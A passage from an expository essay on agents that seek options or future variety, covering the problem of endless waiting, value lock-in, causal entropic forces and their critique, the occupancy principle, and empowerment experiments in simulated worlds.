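Now suppose there is no last period. In the fifth period she can use the stock for 32 or wait and use it next period for 64, so she waits. In the sixth she chooses between 64 and 128, and waits again. Waiting one more period always looks better, but if she always waits, she never uses the stock and gets nothing, which is worse than using it at the beginning for 1.

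Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the philosopher John Pollock, who posed the same problem about wine in 1983. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, and Pollock asks when we should drink it.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne discuss a family of such puzzles in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). In one of them, a man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. At the end of that day God offers him the same deal again, and he accepts it every time, so he spends eternity in Hell. One flaw in his reasoning is that he judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

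The owner of the wine can avoid that mistake and still have a problem. If she expects to open the bottle in some later year, she should wait now. But when that year comes, she will have the same reason to wait. If she expects never to open it, she should open it today, since a good bottle is better than none, and that would make her expectation false. As long as she can always reconsider, she has no reason to fulfil any prediction about when or whether she will drink it.

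Arntzenius and colleagues don't think there is a correct year. They say that when every option has a better one above it, there is no single answer to what one should do, and we can only rank the options. If the wine's quality approaches a ceiling, the owner can get very close to it by choosing a late year. If each year halves the remaining gap, less than a thousandth of the original gap is left after ten years. This isn't possible with a stock that doubles without limit, because it has no ceiling.

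If she can bind herself to open the bottle in the twentieth year, with no way to change her mind, she will get a very good bottle, though not the best possible, because there is no best. Arntzenius and colleagues add that perfectly rational people may end up badly off just because they can't bind themselves.

Charitable foundations face a version of this problem because money they don't give away can grow. NCFP's *Alternatives to Perpetuity* (2005), a guide for foundations, describes the "sunset", a closing date that a foundation usually writes into its trust document or bylaws. The Beldon Fund, an environmental foundation, decided in 1998 to spend all its money and close by 2008.

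Real stocks can also be lost, which weakens the case for waiting. If a stock doubles each period but survives with probability *q*, waiting multiplies its expected yield by 2*q*, so waiting is better only if the chance of loss is below a half. With growth of 1% a year, as in Kelly's example, a yearly risk of about 1% removes the advantage. Using something also doesn't always end its growth. Someone who builds with a hammer may learn to make a better one. The problem of always having reason to wait is most serious for things we use up, such as savings or fuel, and much less serious for knowledge.

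So far the owner has wanted to drink the wine. A collector, by contrast, wants only to have the best possible bottle in his cellar. Both now learn that the fifth period is the last.

| Score in the last period | Open the bottle | Leave it corked |
|---|---|---|
| Drinker | 32 | 0 |
| Collector | 0 | 32 |

A deadline solves the drinker's problem because it gives her a best time to open the bottle. It makes no difference to the collector, who gets exactly what he wants by leaving the bottle corked to the end. He would never commit himself to opening it, because he would lose 32 points.

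An agent whose final objective is to have options is in the collector's position. One could define its objective so that only options remaining after the last period count, in which case it has none either way and is indifferent between opening the bottle and leaving it. It still has no reason to open it. (An agent that follows the occupancy principle does use its options, but unless drinking the wine would let it do more later, it would be as happy to pour the wine down the sink.)

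### Keeping options open for a while

The drinker may still have a good reason to wait if she doesn't yet know which of two bottles will suit the meal. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument about humanity. He wants to avoid lock-in, an event that fixes civilisation's values or institutions for a very long time, perhaps permanently.

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes MacAskill's proposal for a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and can debate what a good life is. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading across the stars. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He suggests that in such a state the risk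 of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and many futures would still be open.

He wants those futures open because we have almost no idea which of them are best, and committing to one now would be a great mistake. This is the argument from ignorance again, applied to a whole civilisation, and it supports waiting only while people are learning enough to justify the risk. Suppose the civilisation must choose between two futures, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and people are now 60% confident about which is which. A century of reflection would raise their confidence to 90%, and a second would raise it to 95%, but each century carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would destroy both futures.

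| When they choose | Chance that both futures survive | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After one century | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| After two centuries | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

In this example, people should wait for one century and then choose between two futures. The number of options stays at two throughout, and waiting is useful only because people learn more about them. An agent that wanted as many options as possible would refuse to choose even after two centuries, because choosing would leave it with one.

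MacAskill's practical suggestions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) include delaying the large-scale settlement of space, perhaps by an agreement that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. He also suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after, say, twenty years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after nineteen years. The report's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

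An expiry date makes a society decide at a time it has fixed in advance, as a sunset date does for a foundation. The long reflection has no such date, so it could run into the problem of the wine. Even after five centuries of debate, somebody could argue that a sixth would make the decision a little better. Forethought recommends steering as well as openness. Steering means making sure that if events push civilisation onto one path, it is a good one.

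Governments can have the same reason to pay for flexibility. In *Import AI 473*, Clark reports that the research institute RAND advises the United States to spend money now on preserving its options, because so much is unknown about the path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Keeping some options open means closing others. A ban on claiming resources in space protects choices that everyone might make later by taking one away from companies now. Closing an option can also create new ones. On his website, also called *The Technium*, Kelly notes that the American electrical system set its voltages and frequencies by 1900 and has kept them ever since, and he says that a technology loses its flexibility once people fix its early defaults. But a common voltage also lets someone buy a lamp in one city and use it in another, so limiting engineers' choices gave everyone else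 more.

Kelly would object to much of this delay. He says that prohibiting a technology only postpones it, and that people learn to steer a technology by using it. MacAskill can accept the first point, because he is asking only for postponement. The second is harder for him to answer. The century of waiting in the example is worth its risk only if people learn a lot during it, and they may learn little about a technology they have agreed not to use. Temporary agreements meet this objection better than bans do. Intelsat's members, for example, could work under interim terms for nine years before the permanent ones took effect.

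## What does an agent do when it seeks the widest spread of future paths?

Two groups of researchers have expressed the pursuit of possibilities as a formula and simulated the results. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) add a force that pushes a simulated object towards positions with more possible futures. In the occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent chooses its own actions to keep its behaviour varied for as long as possible. Both formulas use entropy to measure the spread of future paths, and neither includes food, balance or any other goal. Even so, the simulated systems balance poles, knock things out of tubes and run away from cats. It is less clear how much of this behaviour comes from the formulas and how much from the simulated worlds the researchers built.

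### A force towards more futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Random jostling carries the molecules towards the crumpled arrangements, and we feel the result as a pull. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as

F = T∇S,

where T is the temperature, S is the entropy, and ∇S gives the direction in which the entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Wissner-Gross and Freer apply the idea to whole futures:

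1. Fix the system's present state and a horizon τ.
2. Take every path the system could follow from that state until τ, each with the probability that physics gives it. There are many such paths because the surroundings knock the system about at random.
3. Compute the entropy of these paths, S = −k × the sum of Pr(path) × ln Pr(path), where k is a constant that sets the physical units. This is the causal path entropy of the present state.
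4. Do the same for neighbouring states, and push the system towards those where S is larger. The push is again T∇S, but T is now a number that the experimenters choose to set the strength of the force.

This force depends on what could happen later, unlike the pull of a rubber band, so the simulation has to work out the possible futures before it can apply the force.

In the simulations, the surroundings are a heat bath that gives the object a fresh random kick at short, regular intervals. Wissner-Gross and Freer show that the force then becomes

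F = −(2T / T_bath) × the average of [f × ln Pr(path)],

where f is the first kick and T_bath is the temperature of the bath. An improbable path has a large −ln Pr. If kicks to the right tend to lead into a wide spread of individually improbable paths, the force therefore points to the right. It vanishes if the horizon shrinks to nothing, if neither the system nor its surroundings are random, or if the laws of motion are the same at every position, as they would be on an endless empty plane.

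### What the simulated systems did

The simplest system is a particle in a flat box. The force pushed the particle to the centre, where its random paths have the most room because the walls are furthest away. Under diffusion alone, the particle's average position would drift towards the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it began.

In the second simulation, a pole hung down from a cart, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that from the upright position the cart can easily swing the pole to any other angle. Spinning the pole continuously would also take it through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would reduce the variety of its possible momenta.

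The other two simulations imitate tests that biologists give to animals. In the tool puzzle, a large disc represents the animal. One small disc lies within its reach, and another sits inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. Under the force, the large disc knocked the first small disc into the tube, which dislodged the second so that the large disc could push it around. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs sit in separate compartments, each with a handle at one end of a shared string. The string runs round a bar that holds an object beyond their reach. A separate force acted on each disc. The discs lined up, pushed down on both handles together, and brought the object within reach.

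The force in the tool puzzle acts only on the large disc, but the entropy includes the possible movements of every disc, so freeing the trapped one raises the entropy. In the cooperation puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that a joint pull was much stronger than a single or badly timed one. They also gave the two discs uneven starting positions, so success required coordinating when they began to pull. In all four cases, the force is calculated from the physics of the simulated world, so nothing has to learn, as a crow would, that a disc in a tube will move when another disc hits it.

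Interesting behaviour arose in all four systems when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the cart, the energy scale of the force had to exceed the energy needed to lift the pole, and the horizon had to exceed the time the pole would take to swing through half a circle. Setting these two numbers therefore requires knowing roughly how hard the task is and how long it takes.

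Entropica, the software that applies the force, always has the same objective, which is to increase path entropy. In that sense it doesn't choose its objective, although Inside Science quotes Wissner-Gross as saying, "It actually self-determines what its own objective is." Which actions increase path entropy depends on the puzzle, and the experimenters designed these puzzles so that solving them would increase it. If retrieving the object had left the discs with less room to move, the software probably wouldn't have retrieved it.

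### A quarrel about made-up physics

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. According to the science writer Ball, in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), one of their complaints was that the physics is "made up", since real particles don't obviously behave like this. Ball answers that physicists often ask what would happen if a different law held, especially in cosmology and string theory, which helps them find out which features of a law matter. He adds that this law isn't arbitrary, because physicists already describe light by summing over all its possible paths, and some have proposed that systems far from equilibrium produce entropy as fast as they can.

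Ball also quotes Davis on why they disagree. Davis says physicists may be attracted to a short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, while he and Marcus judge a theory by how much it can explain or compute compared with the best available, and care very little whether it is short.

Both sides can be right, because the simulations may fairly answer a "what if" question without explaining anything about crows or chimpanzees. For them to explain an animal's behaviour, something in the animal would have to approximate the force. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent might do so by imagining sample futures from a learned model of its world, but they don't test whether any animal does.

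Ball withdrew part of his defence after watching a promotional video for Entropica, software that shared its name with Wissner-Gross's start-up. The video claimed that the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to, and Ball wondered whether it had made real money or had only done fairly well in a simple simulated market. He still thought the paper itself was modest, but it proposes causal entropic forces as the basis for a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour and supports this broad claim with only four simulations.

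### Does the force exist?

The physicist Hilbert Kappen (2013) makes a more damaging objection in *Comment*, where he argues that the force should be zero under the original paper's assumptions.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, provided that each step depends only on the state just before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the entropy of the path is also a sum:

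S(start) = entropy of step 1 + average entropy of step 2 + … + average entropy of step n.

If the random kicks have the same distribution everywhere, gravity, springs and hinges affect where each step is likely to end, but not how much randomness the kick adds. For the bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise in the paper, the entropy of a step depends only on the size of the noise. Each term in the sum is therefore the same for every starting state. This makes S the same everywhere, so ∇S is zero and there is no push.

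This follows from the formula for the force. The probability of a path depends only on the size of its kicks, and the first kick is equally likely to go left or right, so the average of f × ln Pr(path) is zero.

This is surprising, because small kicks to an upright pole can lead to very different angles. But the entropy of exact paths doesn't depend on how far apart the paths are, so two paths that differ slightly add as much entropy as two that differ by half a turn.

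Walls can change the result. Suppose a counter sits on a row of five squares, and each second a coin toss moves it one square left or right. The table gives its path entropy in bits (one fair toss is one bit) over three tosses, under three rules for the ends of the row.

| At an end square | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outward toss leaves the counter where it is | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
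| An outward toss takes it off the row for good | 2 | 2.75 | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |
| Only the inward move is possible | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If the counter simply stops at the wall, no square is better than another. If it can fall off, or can no longer move freely once it reaches an end, a causal entropic force would push it inwards.

Kappen allows for absorbing walls, like the edges the counter falls over, but says the reported behaviour would then be entirely a result of the walls. He also says the paper describes its collisions as elastic, meaning that particles bounce off without losing energy, and argues that such bounces leave the entropy unchanged. The paper's main text doesn't call the collisions elastic. It gives paths that lead outside the allowed region a probability of zero, which could mean either that particles bounce or that the calculation discards those paths. If it discards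 them, a particle near a wall would have fewer paths left, and the force would point to the centre. That might explain the particle in the box, but it is less obvious how walls would make a cart swing up its pole.

His other exception is hidden variables. If the recorded path leaves out part of the system, the next step no longer depends only on the last recorded state, and the sum formula fails. Kappen thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles but not the two simpler systems. Little in the paper suggests hidden variables, since Wissner-Gross and Freer say they measure path diversity over every degree of freedom and write the probability of a path as exactly the kind of product his proof needs.

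He also considers continuous time. As the time steps shrink to zero, the path entropy becomes infinite, so the system's paths have to be compared with those of a reference process. That comparison can depend on the starting state and might yield a force, but the paper doesn't specify a reference process.

The simulations may also have measured something other than what the formula defines, a possibility Kappen doesn't discuss. No computer can list every exact path, so a program has to sample some and estimate how spread out they are. If its method treats nearly identical paths as one, the upright pole will score well because its futures soon diverge. The behaviour would then depend on another choice someone has to make, which is how different two paths must be to count separately.

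Wissner-Gross and Freer do not seem to have published a reply. In a second critical note, *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) instead claims priority, saying he had derived the main relations from a simpler model about a decade earlier.

### Two ways to keep the idea

Kappen's proof applies when paths have the probabilities that uniform noise gives them. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014) instead gives every available path the same probability. The path entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, and the probability that an agent takes a step is proportional to the number of paths that step opens. The traveller at the inn has 14 possible action sequences in the two hours after she arrives at the junction, and 5 in the two hours after she arrives at the hamlet. If she must take one of the two roads, she goes to the junction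 with a probability of 14/19, or about 74%.

Mann and Garnett apply the rule to groups. Eight agents each choose one of two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other leads to one, but the agents don't know which is which. The rule predicts that all eight will choose the same door about 17% of the time, compared with less than 1% if each tossed a coin. In a more general version, the group behaves as if each agent copied those before it. If three agents have gone through door A and none through door B, the next chooses A with probability 4/5.

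The agents in this model don't try to maximise entropy. Mann and Garnett say the equal probabilities express an observer's ignorance of what the agents will do in the long run, and they suppose that evolution has produced social habits that fit. So even if the prediction is right, it supports a description of the agents' behaviour but doesn't show that path entropy is their goal.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) keeps the force but changes what triggers it. In its "kicked" variant, the agent acts once at the start of each path. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* places this variant in the same family as empowerment, which counts only variety that depends on the agent's own actions. A pole balanced upright scores well on such a measure because it magnifies a small push.

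### Variety that the agent makes itself

In the causal entropic simulations, the randomness comes from the surroundings. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues let the agent supply it. If an agent in state *s* takes an action *a* and arrives in state *s′*, it scores

−α ln π(a | s) − β ln p(s′ | s, a).

Here π is the probability that the agent chooses that action, and p is the probability that the action leads to that result. When α is 1, an action chosen with probability 1/4 scores ln 4, or about 1.39, and an action chosen with certainty scores 0. Improbable results score in the same way, weighted by β. The discount factor γ again shrinks later scores. Most of the experiments set α to 1 and β to 0, so only variety in the agent's own actions counts.

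Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that a logarithmic score is the only one that gives a higher value to rarer moves, changes smoothly, and adds up over the steps of a path. Kappen's argument depends on the same additivity, which has a similar consequence here. With β at 0, if every state offered the same number of actions and none was a trap, every state would have the same value and the agent would act at random. It favours some actions over others only because some states leave it with more options.

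When β is 0, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(γV), where V is the expected value of the state the action leads to. Suppose one of a mouse's moves leads to plenty of food and another leads into a corner with a cat. The move towards the food has the larger V, so the mouse makes it more often. If two moves have the same V, the mouse makes them equally often, whereas an agent that maximised a reward would have no reason to alternate between them.

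In the researchers' cat-and-mouse experiment, a mouse that sought the widest spread of future paths had a refuge the cat couldn't enter, an obstacle to run around, and a single source of food. It often teased the cat into chasing it round the obstacle, which left the food unguarded, and it ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A second mouse, rewarded simply for being alive, ran clockwise up to 90% of the time. The researchers made the second mouse act at random often enough that both mice lived equally long on average, so greater risk-taking alone doesn't explain the first mouse's variety.

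A cart following this principle constantly swung its pole from side to side, which the researchers call dancing, while a cart rewarded for staying "alive" held its pole almost upright. A simulated four-legged robot following the same principle learned to walk, jump and spin with no reward for doing so. When it could starve and the only food was some distance away, it went straight to the food and wandered only after eating.

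If this theory is right, an agent should keep varying its behaviour even when it has nothing left to learn. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that mice still make random choices after long training on simple tasks, and that adult male birds vary their songs more when alone than when courting. These facts fit the theory, but they also fit the view that animals vary their behaviour to practise or to keep checking their surroundings. The birds are also an awkward example because they sing more predictably when courting, yet it is hard to see how mating gives the bird itself more future paths.

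With β above 0, the agent also seeks unpredictable results, with mixed effects. In one experiment, an agent could press a lever to open or close a fence that confined its randomly moving pet. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time, since the agent gained variety from using the lever. With β at 1, the agent almost always left it open, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a basic form of altruism. But the formula rewards the pet's movements because they are unpredictable, whether or not they benefit the pet. The same term drew another agent into a room where its actions had random effects, although agents that looked further ahead spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* describes a related objective, which scores the variety of states an agent visits. In its three-state example, the best agent chooses an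 uninformative random state and stays there.

### What keeps the agent alive

Death has a value of zero for an occupancy agent, so any life with some variety in it is worth more. But the agent chooses every available action with some probability, including fatal ones. It is more careful when it would lose more variety by dying.

Suppose that at every step an agent has one fatal action and some harmless ones, each of which returns it to the same choice. If β is 0, we can solve the formula for its chance of taking the fatal action.

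| Harmless actions | Chance of choosing death at each step, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 2 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

An agent with four ways to carry on is extremely careful to stay alive, but an agent with only one soon chooses death, because death is its only source of variety. More patience makes this less likely, but even at γ = 0.99, the agent with one harmless action still chooses death about one time in thirty. So the "survival instinct" that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues attribute to their agents is real, but it is weakest in agents with the fewest ways to carry on.

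The agent shows even this much caution only when the objective gives more credit for having more actions. Under the relative version of the objective, which scores how far the agent departs from choosing evenly, the agent provably acts at random whether or not there are fatal states.

The designers also decide what counts as death. The dancing cart "died" if it hit the end of its track or its pole leaned more than 36 degrees, although a real pole at 40 degrees could still move. If neither event were fatal, the cart would have the same five pushes available in every state, and by the formula it would choose among them at random with its pole hanging down. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that fatal states specify what their agent should not do, and that these states and the agent's internal energy are critical for interesting behaviour. They see this as an advantage because the agent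 works out for itself what to do within those limits, but whoever set the limit at 36 degrees had already decided that a fallen pole is bad.

### Entropy under constraints

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* argues that several theories that seem to compete all describe an agent that makes something as varied as possible within a constraint. In empowerment, the agent's actions must have predictable effects. In active inference, a theory on which agents act to meet their prior preferences and reduce their uncertainty, the agent must keep to a characteristic range of outcomes. In the occupancy principle, the agent must accept less variety now to have more later.

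Suppose the traveller has to choose among several toll roads every day and wants to vary her route as much as she can. With no limit on her spending, she should choose each road with equal probability. If her average toll must stay below some amount, the most varied (highest-entropy) policy takes each road with a probability proportional to exp(−λ × toll), where λ is larger when her budget is tighter. The occupancy policy, exp(γV), has the same form, with the loss of future variety in place of the toll.

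The paper argues that the seemingly goal-directed behaviour of occupancy agents depends on a survival constraint that is absent from the formula but implicit in how the model divides the world into states and actions. This agrees with the arithmetic for the cart, which would have no reason to hold up its pole if falling over didn't reduce the actions available to it.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compare their occupancy agent with an active inference agent in the same grid world. The grid has two feeding corners, and an agent must visit a corner to find out whether it has food. Elsewhere, its observations are no better than a coin toss. The active inference agent has equal preferences for every combination of place and energy, except those with zero energy, which it prefers to avoid. The occupancy agent has no such preference, but it can't move at zero energy.

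So both agents avoid starving because of something the designers specified, as a preference in one case and as a rule of the world in the other. But the active inference agent mostly stays around one of the two food sources, where it can eat and stay informed, while the occupancy agent travels between them when it has enough energy.

The objective therefore still affects behaviour once the constraints are in place, because it makes the agent wander when it could have stayed near the food. But the constraints determine which variety the agent will give up, and while some, such as starvation, are facts of nature, others are chosen by designers. The 36-degree rule limits the cart only because somebody wanted the pole to stay up. So even when an objective counts every option, the designers' judgement of what is useful can remain in the model of the world, where it is easier to overlook.

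## How do useless and reversing actions distort the count?

An agent usually has far more ways to act than results it can produce. If a designer counts action sequences, the agent gets credit for waiting, undoing what it just did, and pressing buttons that don't work. Counting outcomes avoids most of this, though the designer still has to decide when two outcomes are different. Empowerment extends this count to worlds where actions have uncertain results.

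### Ten steps in a corridor

Suppose an agent at the closed end of a long corridor has ten turns. On each turn it can move forward one square or stay where it is. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible action sequences but can end on only 11 squares, because its final position depends only on how many times it moves forward. Of those sequences, 252 end five squares from the start, and only one ends ten squares away.

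Now let the agent step back as well, though stepping back at the closed end leaves it where it is. Then give it a dead button, which it can press at any step and which does nothing.

| Available actions | Action sequences | Squares it can end on |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, stay | 1,024 | 11 |
| Forward, stay, back | 59,049 | 11 |
| Forward, stay, back, dead button | 1,048,576 | 11 |

The two new actions multiply the number of sequences by 1,024 but add no squares. An agent that follows the occupancy principle tries to vary its actions as much as possible, so it would still benefit from the button. Ignoring the discount on later steps, the button would raise the most variety the agent could collect from about 15.8 bits to 20.

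Pressing the dead button and staying put are both idle actions, but the first idle action an agent has can be useful. If we count only the squares where the agent could be after exactly ten steps, an agent that can only move forward has one possible result. Being able to stay put adds ten more, because the agent can stop early. A second idle action adds none. If we count every square the agent can reach *within* ten steps, even the first idle action adds none.

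Stepping back also adds no new square at the start, but it becomes useful later. Suppose the agent has gone forward five squares and has five steps left. Without "back" it can end on any of 6 squares, and with "back" on any of 11, including the one where it began. A designer who removed "back" because it seemed redundant at the closed end would eliminate 5 of those 11 outcomes.

The same is true if the agent always looks ten steps ahead from its current square. Without "back", it can reach 11 outcomes from any square in a very long corridor, so no square is better than another. With "back", it can reach 11 from the closed end and one more for each square further along, up to 21 at ten squares out. An agent that wants many outcomes therefore has a reason to walk away from the closed end.

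### Empowerment as a count of results

Engineers describe a telephone line as a channel and measure its capacity, which is the most information a sender can reliably get through it. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied this idea to an agent and its world. The agent's actions are the message sent, the world is the line, and whatever the agent's sensors register afterwards is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

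empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses at the end of it. H(S) is the uncertainty about S when the actions are unknown, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference, I(A; S), is the information that the actions carry about S. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences.

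In a noiseless world, each sequence of actions has one certain result, so H(S | A) is zero. The maximum is then the largest possible value of H(S), which the agent gets by making every outcome equally likely. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that this value is log₂ of the number of distinct outcomes. For the agent at the end of the corridor, it is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, with any of the three sets of actions in the table.

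If the agent chose evenly among its original 1,024 sequences, its actions would carry only about 2.7 bits of information about its final position, since most sequences end near the middle. The probabilities that maximise this information give it a 1/11 chance of ending on each square, however many sequences lead there.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give a more extreme example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Choosing each action with equal probability transmits only about 0.08 bits, as though the agent had almost no control, but its empowerment is 1 bit, the correct value for two distinct results.

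They also describe a state from which an agent can reach two different results, one of them a trap. As the horizon grows from one step to five, more of the possible action sequences end in the trap. If the agent chose evenly among the sequences, its effective number of outcomes would fall from 2 to 1.14. Measured by empowerment, the number stays at 2 because the agent can still choose to avoid the trap.

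The agent uses these probabilities only to score states. In most of the experiments, it works out which state each available action would lead to, computes the empowerment of each state, and takes the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment.

### When actions have uncertain results

Suppose the corridor floor is icy, so that "forward" fails half the time. The agent has one step, and can stay or try to go forward. It can reach two squares, but it can't be sure of reaching the second, so its empowerment should be less than 1 bit. The standard method for finding the value is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

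1. Give each action the same probability. The agent then ends on the first square three-quarters of the time and on the second square one-quarter of the time.
2. Score each action by how much its own results differ from that average. "Stay" scores 0.42 bits and "forward" scores 0.21.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. "Stay" rises from 0.5 to about 0.54.
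4. Repeat until the average score stops changing.

The probabilities settle at 0.6 for "stay" and 0.4 for "forward". Both actions then score 0.32 bits, which is the agent's empowerment. Since 2 to the power of 0.32 is about 1.25, the unreliable second square counts as a quarter of an outcome.

The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so the calculation soon requires too much computation. In the version Jung and colleagues use for continuous states, the computation in each round also grows with the square of the number of sequences. The ten-step corridor with "back" has about 3.5 billion pairs of sequences, and adding the dead button raises this to 1.1 trillion. The button would therefore multiply the work by about 300 without changing the answer.

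*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as too slow to control a robot while it moves, and *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that researchers can often only approximate true empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the sequences that contribute most. In the noiseless corridor, it keeps one sequence for each square, or 11 out of 59,049, and then searches onwards from the ends of those 11. The method works better with a little noise, because the results of sequences that end close together then overlap, so it favours sequences that end further apart. Without noise, two neighbouring squares are worth as much as two distant ones.

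Most of these calculations assume that the agent fixes all its actions in advance. If it can watch what happens and adjust, its empowerment stays the same or rises. In the noiseless corridor, watching doesn't help it reach more squares. But if the ice sometimes carried the agent a square too far, "back" would be useful even at the start, because the agent could use it to correct the slip.

### Mazes, boxes and poles

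One of the first tests placed an agent in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. It could move in four directions or do nothing, and it sensed only its own position. Over five steps it had 3,125 action sequences, but Salge and colleagues report that its empowerment ranged from only 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 squares. The most limiting square in the maze was therefore as limiting as the end of the corridor. Squares with higher empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to all the other squares, including those more than five steps away. An agent could therefore find the centre of this maze without a full map, though nobody yet knows how many other worlds have this property.

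In another experiment, a box sat in the middle of an open grid. The experimenters varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense where the box was.

| | Agent senses the box | Agent does not sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box moves when pushed | Empowerment is higher near the box | Empowerment is the same everywhere |
| Box is fixed | Empowerment is lower near the box | Empowerment is lower near the box |

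A fixed box is an obstacle whether or not the agent senses it. But the agent benefits from a movable box only if it senses the box, because two routes to the same square then count as different outcomes if they leave the box in different places. The agent's pushes have the same physical effects whether or not it senses the box.

The experiment also shows that whether an action counts as reversing depends on how it is described. An agent that pushes the box and then steps back restores its own position but not the box's.

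Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment on a pole hinged to a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and it considered all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes. It sensed only the pole's final angle, which the researchers sorted into 101 bins. When the cart and pole started at rest, empowerment was highest with the pole upright. Beyond a critical angle, empowerment was zero because the pole would fall whatever the agent did.

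A controller that always chose the push leading to the higher empowerment kept the pole balanced, though nobody had given it that task. Unlike the occupancy agent's cart, it didn't need a rule that a leaning pole counts as death. The critical angle depended on how hard the agent could push and how far ahead it looked. Some states in which the pole was leaning but already swinging back towards upright scored 0.07 bits more than a still, upright pole, but the controller couldn't reach them by itself.

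Klyubin and colleagues concede that someone might want the pole to fall to the right, which maximising empowerment would prevent. An upright pole is still a good starting point, by the argument from ignorance, because the agent can easily let it fall to the right but can't easily raise it again.

Jung and colleagues computed empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi could move in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off, and each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Over three steps, its effective number of outcomes ranged from about 5 to 16. Empowerment was higher near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, near the destination.

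A designer who wanted passengers delivered would have chosen the same subgoals, but empowerment rises at the destination because the taxi can do more there, not because the passenger wants to arrive. A successful delivery also restarts the simulation with the taxi in the centre of the grid, which adds outcomes the taxi couldn't otherwise reach in three steps. At least part of this increase therefore comes from how the researchers programmed the restart.

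### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent in a block world. The agent could change the landscape as well as its own situation, unlike the agents in the maze and on the cart. Its twelve actions included moving, taking an adjacent block of earth, and placing or destroying the block it was carrying. It looked fifteen steps ahead, which gave it about 15 quadrillion action sequences, so it tried 1,000 random sequences from each state it was considering and counted the different locations where it ended up. The arrangement of the blocks didn't count as part of the outcome.

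In the first experiment, the same controller ran three different bodies, each for 1,000 turns in a small world half full of earth. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build a staircase. An agent that could fly destroyed most of the blocks because they were only obstacles to it. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was. The climber and the flyer each produced a world that gave more empowerment to their own kind of body than to the other kind.

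A stream of lava ran across a second world. Touching the lava killed the agent, meaning it could never move again. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream, and crossed to the larger side. Picking up the block and placing it over the lava each increased the number of places the agent could reach, so it did both without planning to build a bridge.

In the third experiment, lava spread across the ground. Most often the agent stood on a small island of earth, sometimes a single block on which it then did nothing. In other runs it dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. It survived all of the roughly 50 trials. Salge and colleagues point out that a penalty for touching lava would also have kept an agent alive, but wouldn't have given it a reason to dig tunnels or build bridges.

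These results are impressive for such a simple objective, but the agents had two large advantages. They could predict exactly how the world would respond to their actions, and the researchers had chosen location as the outcome, so the only thing worth improving was mobility, which staircases and bridges increase. Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent that also sensed the blocks around it might build quite different structures.

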